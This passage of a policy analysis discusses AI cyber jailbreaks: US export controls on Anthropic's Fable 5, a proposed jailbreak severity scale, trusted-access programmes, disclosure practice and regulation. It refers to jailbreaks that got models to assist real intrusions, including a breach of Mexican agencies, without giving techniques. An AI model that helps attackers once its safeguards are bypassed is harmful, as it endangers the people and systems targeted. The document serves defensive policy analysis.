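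Neither fits the case well. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter doesn't identify the item. Earlier attempts to control AI models had focused on their weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy of a model. Fable 5's weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses it, so a control on the weights would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some who might have been needed for the repair, but not its foreign customers.

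To apply export controls to customers, the government has to treat either remote use or the model's answers as an export. Remote use is the harder case to make. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the department said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power, though legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency already has.

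Rozenshtein thinks there is a better argument that some answers are themselves controlled technology, since a model could provide information for building hacking tools. But this would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block such answers. The legal argument, like the security argument, therefore depends on the disputed strength of those safeguards.

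The military intelligence power concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, while the order covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for extending a licence requirement on these grounds to all foreign nationals.

Nationality is also a poor way to separate attackers from defenders. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost the model because of a foreign government's decision.

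Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The department lifted the controls within about two weeks, which may leave the court with little to decide. If so, the main legal questions will remain open until the government imposes similar controls again.

### Anthropic's scale for rating jailbreaks

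On the day the government lifted the controls, Anthropic proposed that the industry agree on how to rate jailbreaks. It was drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme to give defenders access to Mythos models, so Amazon was helping to write the rules for judging findings like its own. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the idea to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws.

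Anthropic soon published an early draft, called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | A high score means | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Existing tools already give the attacker the same help |
| Breadth | The technique works on many kinds of task or target | It works on only one vulnerability |
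| Ease of weaponisation | Someone who knows the technique can quickly turn it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts |
| Discoverability | The technique is public or very easy to find | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret |

Capability gain concerns expertise in security, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak can therefore be very hard to use but valuable to an expert, or easy for anyone to use but not very useful. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain if the attacker needs expert knowledge to tell which are right. GTG-1002's operators had this problem when Claude invented passwords and they had to check its work.

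The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into a level: none (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) or critical (4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, however, the rater assigns level 0 without scoring the other three.

Raters can raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer had no quick way to repair the safeguards, or if attackers could combine the jailbreak with another one. Because raters can't lower the level, a company can't calculate an embarrassing result and then argue for a lower one. The company can still choose low scores to begin with, and a single zero for capability gain outweighs all the other scores.

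Anthropic says it will use the levels to decide how quickly to respond. It promises to start work on preliminary measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that someone is already using to devastate power grids or banks. A company that waited for such evidence would be acting very late, though this is only an example.

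### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a December 2021 vulnerability in Log4j. Log4j is a free component that a huge number of programs used to record their activity. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the vulnerability at the time. A jailbreak that got a model to find it would have given an attacker access to many systems whose owners did not know they were exposed, so the jailbreak's capability gain would have been high.

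If the jailbreak worked only for Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. The rater could still treat it as an emergency, because the draft lists a new and hard-to-find flaw in such widely used software as a reason to raise the level.

If someone jailbroke a model into finding Log4Shell today, the jailbreak would get a rating of level 0, even if it were public and worked on the first attempt. Every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the scoring ends there.

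This result is sensible even though some government agencies may still run unpatched copies of Log4j, because an attacker can find those copies with a free scanner. If the jailbroken model also exploited the flaw and moved through the network, a scanner would be the wrong comparison, and the rater would have to consider what other tools could do the whole job.

A rating can become outdated even if nobody repairs the safeguards. On short security tasks, open-weight models have recently been only four or five months behind commercial ones, so a jailbreak with a high capability gain in January might have almost none by summer. The rule against lowering a level does not necessarily prevent this, because Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of the assessment. Published ratings should therefore include their date.

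The jailbreak in the Amazon report would probably rate level 0 on the scale if Anthropic's replication is right. The government would then have restricted a model worldwide over a jailbreak at the bottom of the scale. If the technique could also have found flaws that no other model can, the capability gain would be high and the government's reaction much easier to defend.

### Choosing the baseline

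The rating in each of these examples depends on the baseline, meaning the tools the rater assumes an attacker already has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had already recognised this problem in its work on AI risks more generally. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question on which the industry might benefit from a common approach.

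Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with scanners, public hacking tools and similar widely available resources. Anthropic's earlier summary also mentioned other, weaker AI models. Including them is reasonable if anyone can download the model, or if a commercial model gives the help without a jailbreak. It would be a mistake to count help that attackers can get only by jailbreaking a competitor's model. If three companies' models had the same weakness, each company could point to the other two and rate its own jailbreak at zero, even though attackers would lose the ability if all three repaired their safeguards.

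The right baseline also depends on the attacker's skill, but Anthropic's scale gives its top score to help that benefits experts. This makes sense for the most sophisticated attacks, but governments also have to worry about less skilled people who attack many poorly defended agencies.

The Mexican breach is hard to rate for this reason. Dragos found nothing new in the techniques, so a rater who considered only technical sophistication might choose a low score for capability gain. But Claude and GPT-4.1 did work that one person could hardly have done alone in seven weeks, and a rater might give a high score for that volume. The draft gives credit for speeding up experts, but people who have studied the Mexican operator disagree about whether that person was an expert.

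### Whether it makes sense to add the scores

The harm from a jailbreak should be roughly the product of how much it helps with each task, how many tasks it works on, and how many people can find and use it. Anthropic adds its scores instead, but this can give the same result if each additional point multiplies the risk. For example, if every point triples the risk, a jailbreak with two points on one axis and three on another has 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ times the risk of one with no points on either.

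This is also why capability gain needs its own rule. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, however many people know about it. Without the rule, a useless jailbreak that was broad, easy and public would get a higher total than a dangerous one that was narrow and secret.

The weakness of this rating is the assumption that a point is worth the same on every axis. Suppose each point of capability gain multiplies the risk by ten, while each point of discoverability only doubles it. Suppose also that two jailbreaks are equally broad and equally easy to use. The first has four points for capability gain and none for discoverability, and the second has one point for capability gain and three for discoverability. They would get the same total, but the first would be 125 times as dangerous. These multipliers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

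Breadth has a similar problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk subjects. A jailbreak that helped only with attacks on water treatment plants would score low for breadth, yet it could be worse than one that helped with many minor crimes. A rater could correct this by raising the level, but the result would then depend on judgement rather than the scores.

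Discoverability is the least stable of the four. A secret jailbreak can go from the lowest score to the highest in an afternoon if someone posts it online. Discoverability also matters less when the likely attacker is a foreign intelligence service, which can have specialists search for months and won't announce what they find. A developer would do better to base the urgency of a repair on what the jailbreak would score if everyone knew about it.

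*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposes a different set of four axes and no formula for combining them. Three largely overlap with Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the help is, and how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique. The fourth, depth, separates jailbreaks that get a single answer from those that keep working through a long conversation or agent task.

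Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale because it would capture the gap the UK institute found between getting single answers from Fable 5 and getting it to finish long tasks. Without depth, raters would have to fit this gap into capability gain or breadth, and they might do so in different ways.

### Whether developers should rate their own failures

A developer is in some ways well placed to rate a jailbreak of its own model. It knows the model, can search its records for signs that attackers have used the technique, and can start work immediately. But it has a strong interest in a low rating, especially now that a serious jailbreak might lead the government to restrict the model.

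Anthropic's position is particularly awkward because it published the scale just after a dispute in which it mainly argued that other models could do the same thing. The scale makes that argument decisive. Uplift is still the right thing to measure, but Anthropic also chose the comparison models and ran the tests, and it published few details about the models or the tests.

The government is not always a neutral judge either. Just Security noted speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, and a secret rating by the department that issued the order would not have ended that speculation. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and then rate it. Testing all the models the same way would largely settle the argument over the baseline. The agencies would still need to publish enough of their reasoning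 for outsiders to see that they had treated the companies equally.

Honest raters would disagree too. In the CyberDualEval study, pairs of security experts using a four-point scale gave the same rating only 52.5% of the time. If two raters agreed that often on each of Anthropic's four axes, and agreement on each axis was independent, they would agree on all four about 8% of the time. Many of those disagreements would be too small to change the final level. A disagreement over whether capability gain is zero or one could matter much more, so that score in particular should have a second rater from outside the company.

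*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the independent research organisation FAR.AI, uses a simpler measure, the estimated amount an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. In July 2026, testers could not reliably jailbreak Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could do so with Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. This cost is easier to check than a severity score, and someone other than the developer estimates it. However, it doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from a jailbreak, so it could supplement Anthropic's scale but not replace it.

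Microsoft, one of the companies helping with the draft scale, has since argued for more outside scrutiny of AI in general. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (December 2026) calls for developers' own evaluations, independent assessment by qualified third parties, and government testing for the most consequential risks, with more external scrutiny as the risk grows. The same principle could apply to jailbreaks, with developers rating the ordinary ones and outsiders checking any that might be severe. Outsiders would also have to check a sample of the low ratings, in case a developer had rated a serious jailbreak as minor.

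### Progress towards a shared standard

Companies had not publicly adopted a shared scale by early December 2026. The latest step was a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, which Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. The forum would rate jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like the first three axes of Anthropic's draft. The forum's involvement also brings in OpenAI, which Anthropic had not named among its partners in June.

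Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a standards body for AI safety and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, they intend to do this without government oversight. If such a body rated jailbreaks, a company would no longer be the only judge of its own failures. But the members would all have a reason to be lenient, because each would know that the others would soon be rating its models.

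An industry scale also wouldn't bind the government. A company could rate a jailbreak as low and still receive another order, unless the Commerce Department used the same scale and announced which levels would lead it to act.

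## Policies for access, reporting and release

The June 2026 order against Anthropic cut off defenders along with everyone else, because the company couldn't quickly tell which customers it was still allowed to serve. Trusted access schemes sort customers in advance by who they are and what work they do. This lets a company keep strict safeguards on its public model while giving defenders the help those safeguards block, though it doesn't make the public model harder to jailbreak.

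### How OpenAI and Anthropic verify defenders

OpenAI started with Trusted Access for Cyber, which gave verified defenders more precise safeguards on GPT-5.5 and let some of them preview a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two new tiers that August. Daybreak Blue offers general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specially for security research and authorised testing. OpenAI verifies applicants' identities, makes them attest that their work is authorised, and monitors what they do.

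Red's main attraction was GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had trained to refuse less. OpenAI measured how often each model completed advanced security requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

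Blue removes the monitors around the model, which raised the completion rate by only half a percentage point, so Sol's own refusal training must have been blocking nearly all of these requests. The test measures whether a model responds, not whether its answer works. On tests of skill, GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at some tasks and worse at others, so its biggest advantage is that it refuses fewer requests. This also makes a Red account worth stealing, because whoever controls one has little need for a jailbreak.

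As of late November, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and only organisations can apply for Red. Independent researchers can therefore get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol but generally not from Astra. Even organisations with Red need separate approval to use GPT-6 Cyber.

Anthropic began with about 50 hand-picked organisations, which joined Project Glasswing in April 2026. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The new members included suppliers of power, water and health care, and organisations whose software many governments use. In about two months, the original partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. This is the best public evidence that trusted access helps defenders, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of the flaws an ordinary model could have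 found.

A separate scheme is open to many more people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has had three tiers since October.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to attacks and checking reported vulnerabilities |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
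| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |

Anthropic gives individuals more access than OpenAI does, since even its lowest tier includes Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable security model. Individual applicants must show a government identity document and describe the work, and may have to take a live photograph. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. These checks establish who an applicant is, which makes it easier to ban or prosecute them later, but they are much weaker evidence of the applicant's intentions.

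Anthropic therefore continues to monitor approved users. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps users' data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. A government agency may reasonably hesitate to leave details of its own weaknesses with a supplier for that long. Some customers are exempt, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data themselves.

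### Small and foreign defenders

Red Team Access, the tier for people who test defences by attacking them, has the strictest requirements. A firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year and have at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and recent evidence of real work, such as a redacted report. Every applicant must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices.

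Without such rules, a criminal could register a company and apply for access the same day. But a two-person firm that tests town councils' networks may struggle to comply. Applicants also have to wait for a review, unlike attackers who already have a working jailbreak, and Anthropic says high demand is pushing reviews past its two-week target.

Foreign defenders, such as a power company's testers, may also depend partly on Washington's approval, because Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026) connects such models with wider questions about access and institutional capacity. Capacity matters because a licence for the best model doesn't make an agency much safer if it has nobody to fix the flaws the model finds.

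The companies also have a commercial interest in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access lets a company sell its models' most dangerous abilities while restricting them, and a large customer may get the company's attention more easily than a rural hospital. OpenAI does say that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee approval.

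Suppliers can help smaller organisations by giving them a model's results without access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos in the background and return only a particular output, such as a suggested patch. A hospital could use one without AI expertise, and its staff could not ask the model for an attack. This approach suits routine repairs better than an investigation in which each question depends on the last answer. A patch also reveals something about the flaw it repairs, so the supplier still has to control whose software its customers examine.

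Verification will get harder as these schemes grow. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Suppose 300,000 had access and one in 10,000 was malicious or lost control of an account. Then 30 attackers could use a model with reduced safeguards. Criminals already steal access keys to ordinary AI accounts. Anthropic's highest tiers don't allow long-lived keys, and OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with physical security keys since September. These measures make theft harder but do little to stop a dishonest employee from misusing legitimate access.

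### Reporting jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme for reporting suspected cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform that passes security researchers' reports to companies. OpenAI says it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, changes its safeguards and tests them again. Such programmes can prevent an attack only if the person who finds a jailbreak reports it rather than using or selling it. Bug bounties, which pay for valid reports, are meant to encourage reporting.

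Anthropic's private competition received 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak. Checking them at ten minutes each would take one person about eight weeks of full-time work. The round-the-clock team that Anthropic promised for reviewing reports is therefore useful only if it can quickly pick out the few serious ones.

Anthropic has also promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let officials test the repaired safeguards, and show them its threat reports before publication. Officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak through Amazon, so earlier contact with Anthropic might have let both sides examine the same evidence before the dispute escalated. But the promises are voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

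Some laws require AI developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline and takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

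These laws mainly concern harm rather than jailbreaks. California's definition depends largely on deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. A universal jailbreak that a researcher reported before anyone used it would probably not qualify. A breach like the Mexican one might not either, since the attacker copied data and nobody is known to have been physically hurt. The EU's definition also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so it might include a large theft of personal records.

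Legislators could close much of this gap by requiring developers to report severe jailbreaks as well as incidents. Deciding which jailbreaks are severe would be difficult, and the industry still disagrees about it. A government would also have to protect the reports carefully, because a collection of working jailbreaks would be very valuable to spies.

### Publishing a finding without the method

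Researchers who find a software flaw usually give its maker time to repair it before they publish the details. Publishing after a repair is less safe for a jailbreak, because the method may still work on another company's model, or on the repaired model after a small change. A developer also can't show that it has blocked every variation.

The UK AI Security Institute's results for GPT-5.6 include the model's name, the kind of help obtained, roughly how long the work took and whether the jailbreak kept working during long tasks, but leave out the prompts. A government can use that information to judge a supplier, and an attacker learns little beyond the fact that a jailbreak is possible. These results suggest a better approach than GAO's, which also withheld the products' names and so made its tests less useful to buyers.

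Leaving the method out of a published report makes the finding harder to check, so the researcher should give the full record to the developer and to an independent tester who can reproduce the result. A researcher who fears that the developer will deny the finding can also publish a hash, a short code that is calculated from the record but doesn't reveal its contents. If the record is released later, anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. A match proves that the researcher had the record when the hash was published, but someone still has to test the jailbreak to show that it worked.

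### The executive order of June 2026

Governments can also look for problems before a model reaches the public. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order that gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

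The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for such models. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes earlier agreements under which NIST, the US standards agency, could examine major models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency, and a classified test seems unlikely to increase it.

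The order has a more basic weakness as a policy on jailbreaks, because its test measures what a model can do, not how well its safeguards work. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a test of ability alone would rate them as equally dangerous. The risk from the public version depends on how difficult it is to jailbreak, which the order doesn't require the government to measure.

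Thirty days would be long enough for a useful test of safeguards, since the UK institute often broke GPT-5.6's safeguards within hours. Most of the month would probably go to repairs and further testing. But participation is voluntary, and careless developers have the most to gain from not taking part.

Deciding which models to cover will also be hard. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations calls this the order's most consequential provision and the most difficult to carry out. If the threshold stays fixed while models improve, it will eventually cover ordinary products. If the government keeps raising it, a model that was too dangerous to release in June might not need review the following spring, though that could be the right result if defenders have caught up by then.

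The order also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This may deter criminals within reach of American courts, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors also can't charge someone like the Mexican operator until they identify them.

### Whether the framework amounts to licensing

On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling this "bad news" and saying that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved the general release, which followed a day later.

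Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government used its voluntary system to shape the release of two of the most powerful models. The government used export controls against Anthropic and a request to OpenAI, but both interventions came before the August deadline for agencies to design that system.

Critics with different politics regard the result as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in effect created compulsory advance approval, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 confirmed this. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" because other companies had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the government acted after a release and without agreed thresholds, and calls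 this the worst kind of licensing.

The other side has a good legal argument. OpenAI agreed to a request, and nobody has pointed to a law under which it could have been punished for refusing. Just Security argues that a true licensing system would need authority from Congress, which the order doesn't invoke, and that courts would quickly block a system that lacked it. But a company that expects an order on a Friday evening may prefer cooperating to winning in court months later.

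"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6. It is harder to say whether it describes the system that followed, because the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but has kept it secret. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, reports that the group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, says it remains unclear which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

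The UK institute found some of the most serious weaknesses in American models. If the framework stopped companies from giving the institute early access, the public might lose its most informative source on safeguards.

The secrecy also makes the benefits hard to judge. The limited release of GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days and kept the model from defenders outside the chosen group. The delay was probably worthwhile if officials found a serious jailbreak in that time and OpenAI repaired it, but probably not if they only repeated tests that others had done.

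### Congress and the UK institute

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to make that power temporary, require disclosure, allow court challenges and perhaps give itself a way to overrule the president. It describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues.

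The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use, which would give an order like the one against Anthropic a firmer legal basis. On its own, the act would give the government more power over hosted models without specifying how dangerous a jailbreak must be before officials use that power. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends in early January 2027.

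The UK institute tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. Its work covers safeguards as well as abilities, unlike the American test, and companies have published some of its least flattering findings. Developers may be more open with a tester that can't punish them, but a company can release a model before the testing is complete, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

The institute never got to check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. A law could address this by requiring developers to let an outside tester check the version that customers will use. The check would take a few days at most if the repair to the safeguards worked, and it wouldn't give the tester power over the release.

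### Models that anyone can download

All these rules depend on a company controlling access to the model. Someone who runs a downloaded model has no account for the company to close and can leave out the separate programs that monitor requests and answers. The downloaded model retains its refusal training, but the user can weaken it by training the model further. The open-weight models in CyberDualEval rarely refused even without this further training.

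Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only if applied at the right points. One is before a model's weights are published, because afterwards the government would have to find and delete copies all over the world.

An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that government safety reviews should cover open-weight models and that those that fail should be banned. Opponents say that users can remove the safeguards anyway. As the essay notes, people can sometimes do this with closed models too, for instance by training them further, but the company hosting a closed model can inspect the altered version and stop running it. The essay also quotes a stronger objection, that published weights spread worldwide within minutes, so an American ban would stop only people who obey American law.

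An American review also would not bind a developer in another country. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and that independent measures put the model within one generation of the best American ones. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and that they might release them without safeguards against misuse.

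American developers could also challenge restrictions in court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections either way.

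Rules that cover only hosted services can delay attackers from gaining an ability but can't permanently deny it to them. If every American developer waited 30 days for a government review and open-weight developers didn't, the American models' lead of four to five months on short security tasks would shrink by roughly a fifth. The lead would shrink less if the open-weight developers were learning from the American models' answers, since the wait would slow them too.

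How defenders use the time matters more than how much of it they have. Under the executive order, the government gets up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. If officials take the full period, the companies that write most of the vulnerable software may wait a month for access. Giving the partners access at the same time as the government would avoid this delay, but it would also give more people a model that nobody outside its developer had tested.

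Some opponents of regulation argue that restrictions help China. Lawfare notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order against Anthropic and advertised access without borders. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* says the 18-day suspension helped Chinese open-weight developers. The order can't have caused Z.ai to build a model that it released the next day. It may have persuaded some customers that they could lose access to an American model without warning, which would be a real harm, though hard to measure.

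### Defending government systems

Fixing a vulnerability closes it to every attacker, whether they use a jailbroken Claude, an open-weight model or no AI at all. Strong passwords and well-separated networks also help protect against all of these attackers. This is the main argument for governments to spend money on securing their own systems instead of relying on safeguards that other people control.

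The Mexican breach supports it. The attack succeeded partly because of unpatched software, and at the Monterrey water utility, ordinary password protection apparently kept the operator out of the industrial systems after an AI company's safeguards had failed.

Much of the June executive order follows this approach. It gave the cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to issue directives for defending civilian federal systems. It also told CISA to make defensive tools, including the most capable models where appropriate, easier for state and local authorities, rural hospitals and small utilities to obtain. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they search for vulnerabilities and distribute patches.

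The order did not provide new money, however. It depends on funds that Congress makes available, and it asked officials to check whether existing grants could support better tools for finding vulnerabilities. A small town with obsolete software may need a new system and someone to run it more than it needs tools for finding flaws.

AI has also made finding flaws much faster than repairing them. The first Glasswing partners reported 10,000 flaws, or about 200 for each organisation and 25 a week. A team that could verify and repair ten a week would add 15 to its backlog every week. Anthropic accepts that verification, disclosure and patching are now the bottleneck. It has offered $35 million in Claude credits to help secure open-source software, but the credits can only pay for a model to write patches, not for volunteers to review them.

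A patch can increase the danger to organisations that are slow to install it, because attackers can work out from the update what it repaired. Google found an automated system that did this. An agency that takes six weeks to test each update could once expect some of that time to pass without attacks. Now it may need to isolate the affected computers on the first day.

Operational technology is even harder to patch, because operators can't easily stop a water plant to install software. Patching also has to be very thorough, because an agency that fixes 19 of 20 flaws still leaves one way in. Monitoring and separate networks limit what intruders can do after getting in, even if they used an unknown vulnerability. These protections need staff who will respond to an alarm at night, which is probably the hardest part for a small public body to afford.

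None of this makes safeguards pointless. Governments will take years to replace their worst systems, and a jailbroken model can attack those systems today.

### The case for stricter rules

The best argument for stricter rules is that when safeguards are voluntary, attackers can choose a model from the least careful company. FAR.AI's testers found some companies' models far easier to jailbreak than others. A compulsory minimum would raise the weakest hosted models towards a standard that other companies have already reached, so it should be achievable.

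NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that the executive order, though it rules out a compulsory system, has already built much of the structure that a workable one would need. Congress could add tests of safeguards and a requirement to retest repairs. Clear published rules might also suit developers better than the treatment Anthropic received. The company has called for strong regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models.

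A compulsory system would still have to define an acceptable result. Requiring that a model have no universal jailbreaks would probably keep every capable model off the market, because OpenAI expects any model to have some. Setting a minimum for the time and skill needed to find one would be more realistic, but regulators would have to revise it regularly because testers keep improving.

### The case for looser rules

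The strongest reason for looser rules is that strict safeguards and delayed releases hinder defenders every day, while their benefit depends on attackers having no good substitute. If a free model can already exploit an agency's known vulnerabilities, making a commercial model refuse the same work protects the agency very little and may prevent its staff from checking whether its systems are vulnerable.

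Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and that they abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. Kristian Stout, in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), warns that even a voluntary review could favour established companies. A large developer can afford to delay releasing a finished model for a month and to employ people to deal with officials, but a new competitor may not.

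This argument is much stronger for routine help than for long, complicated attacks, where the best commercial models have kept a larger lead. It also depends on defenders using the extra freedom. Many of the agencies most at risk have few security staff, and a less restrictive model won't get a server patched in an office where nobody is responsible for it.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far commercial models are ahead of free ones at a particular task. A rule could require strong safeguards only for help that no free model gives, and relax them as free models catch up. Regulators would need to repeat the UK institute's comparison every few months and include long attacks as well as short tasks. They would also have to accept that a safeguard may stop being justified within months.
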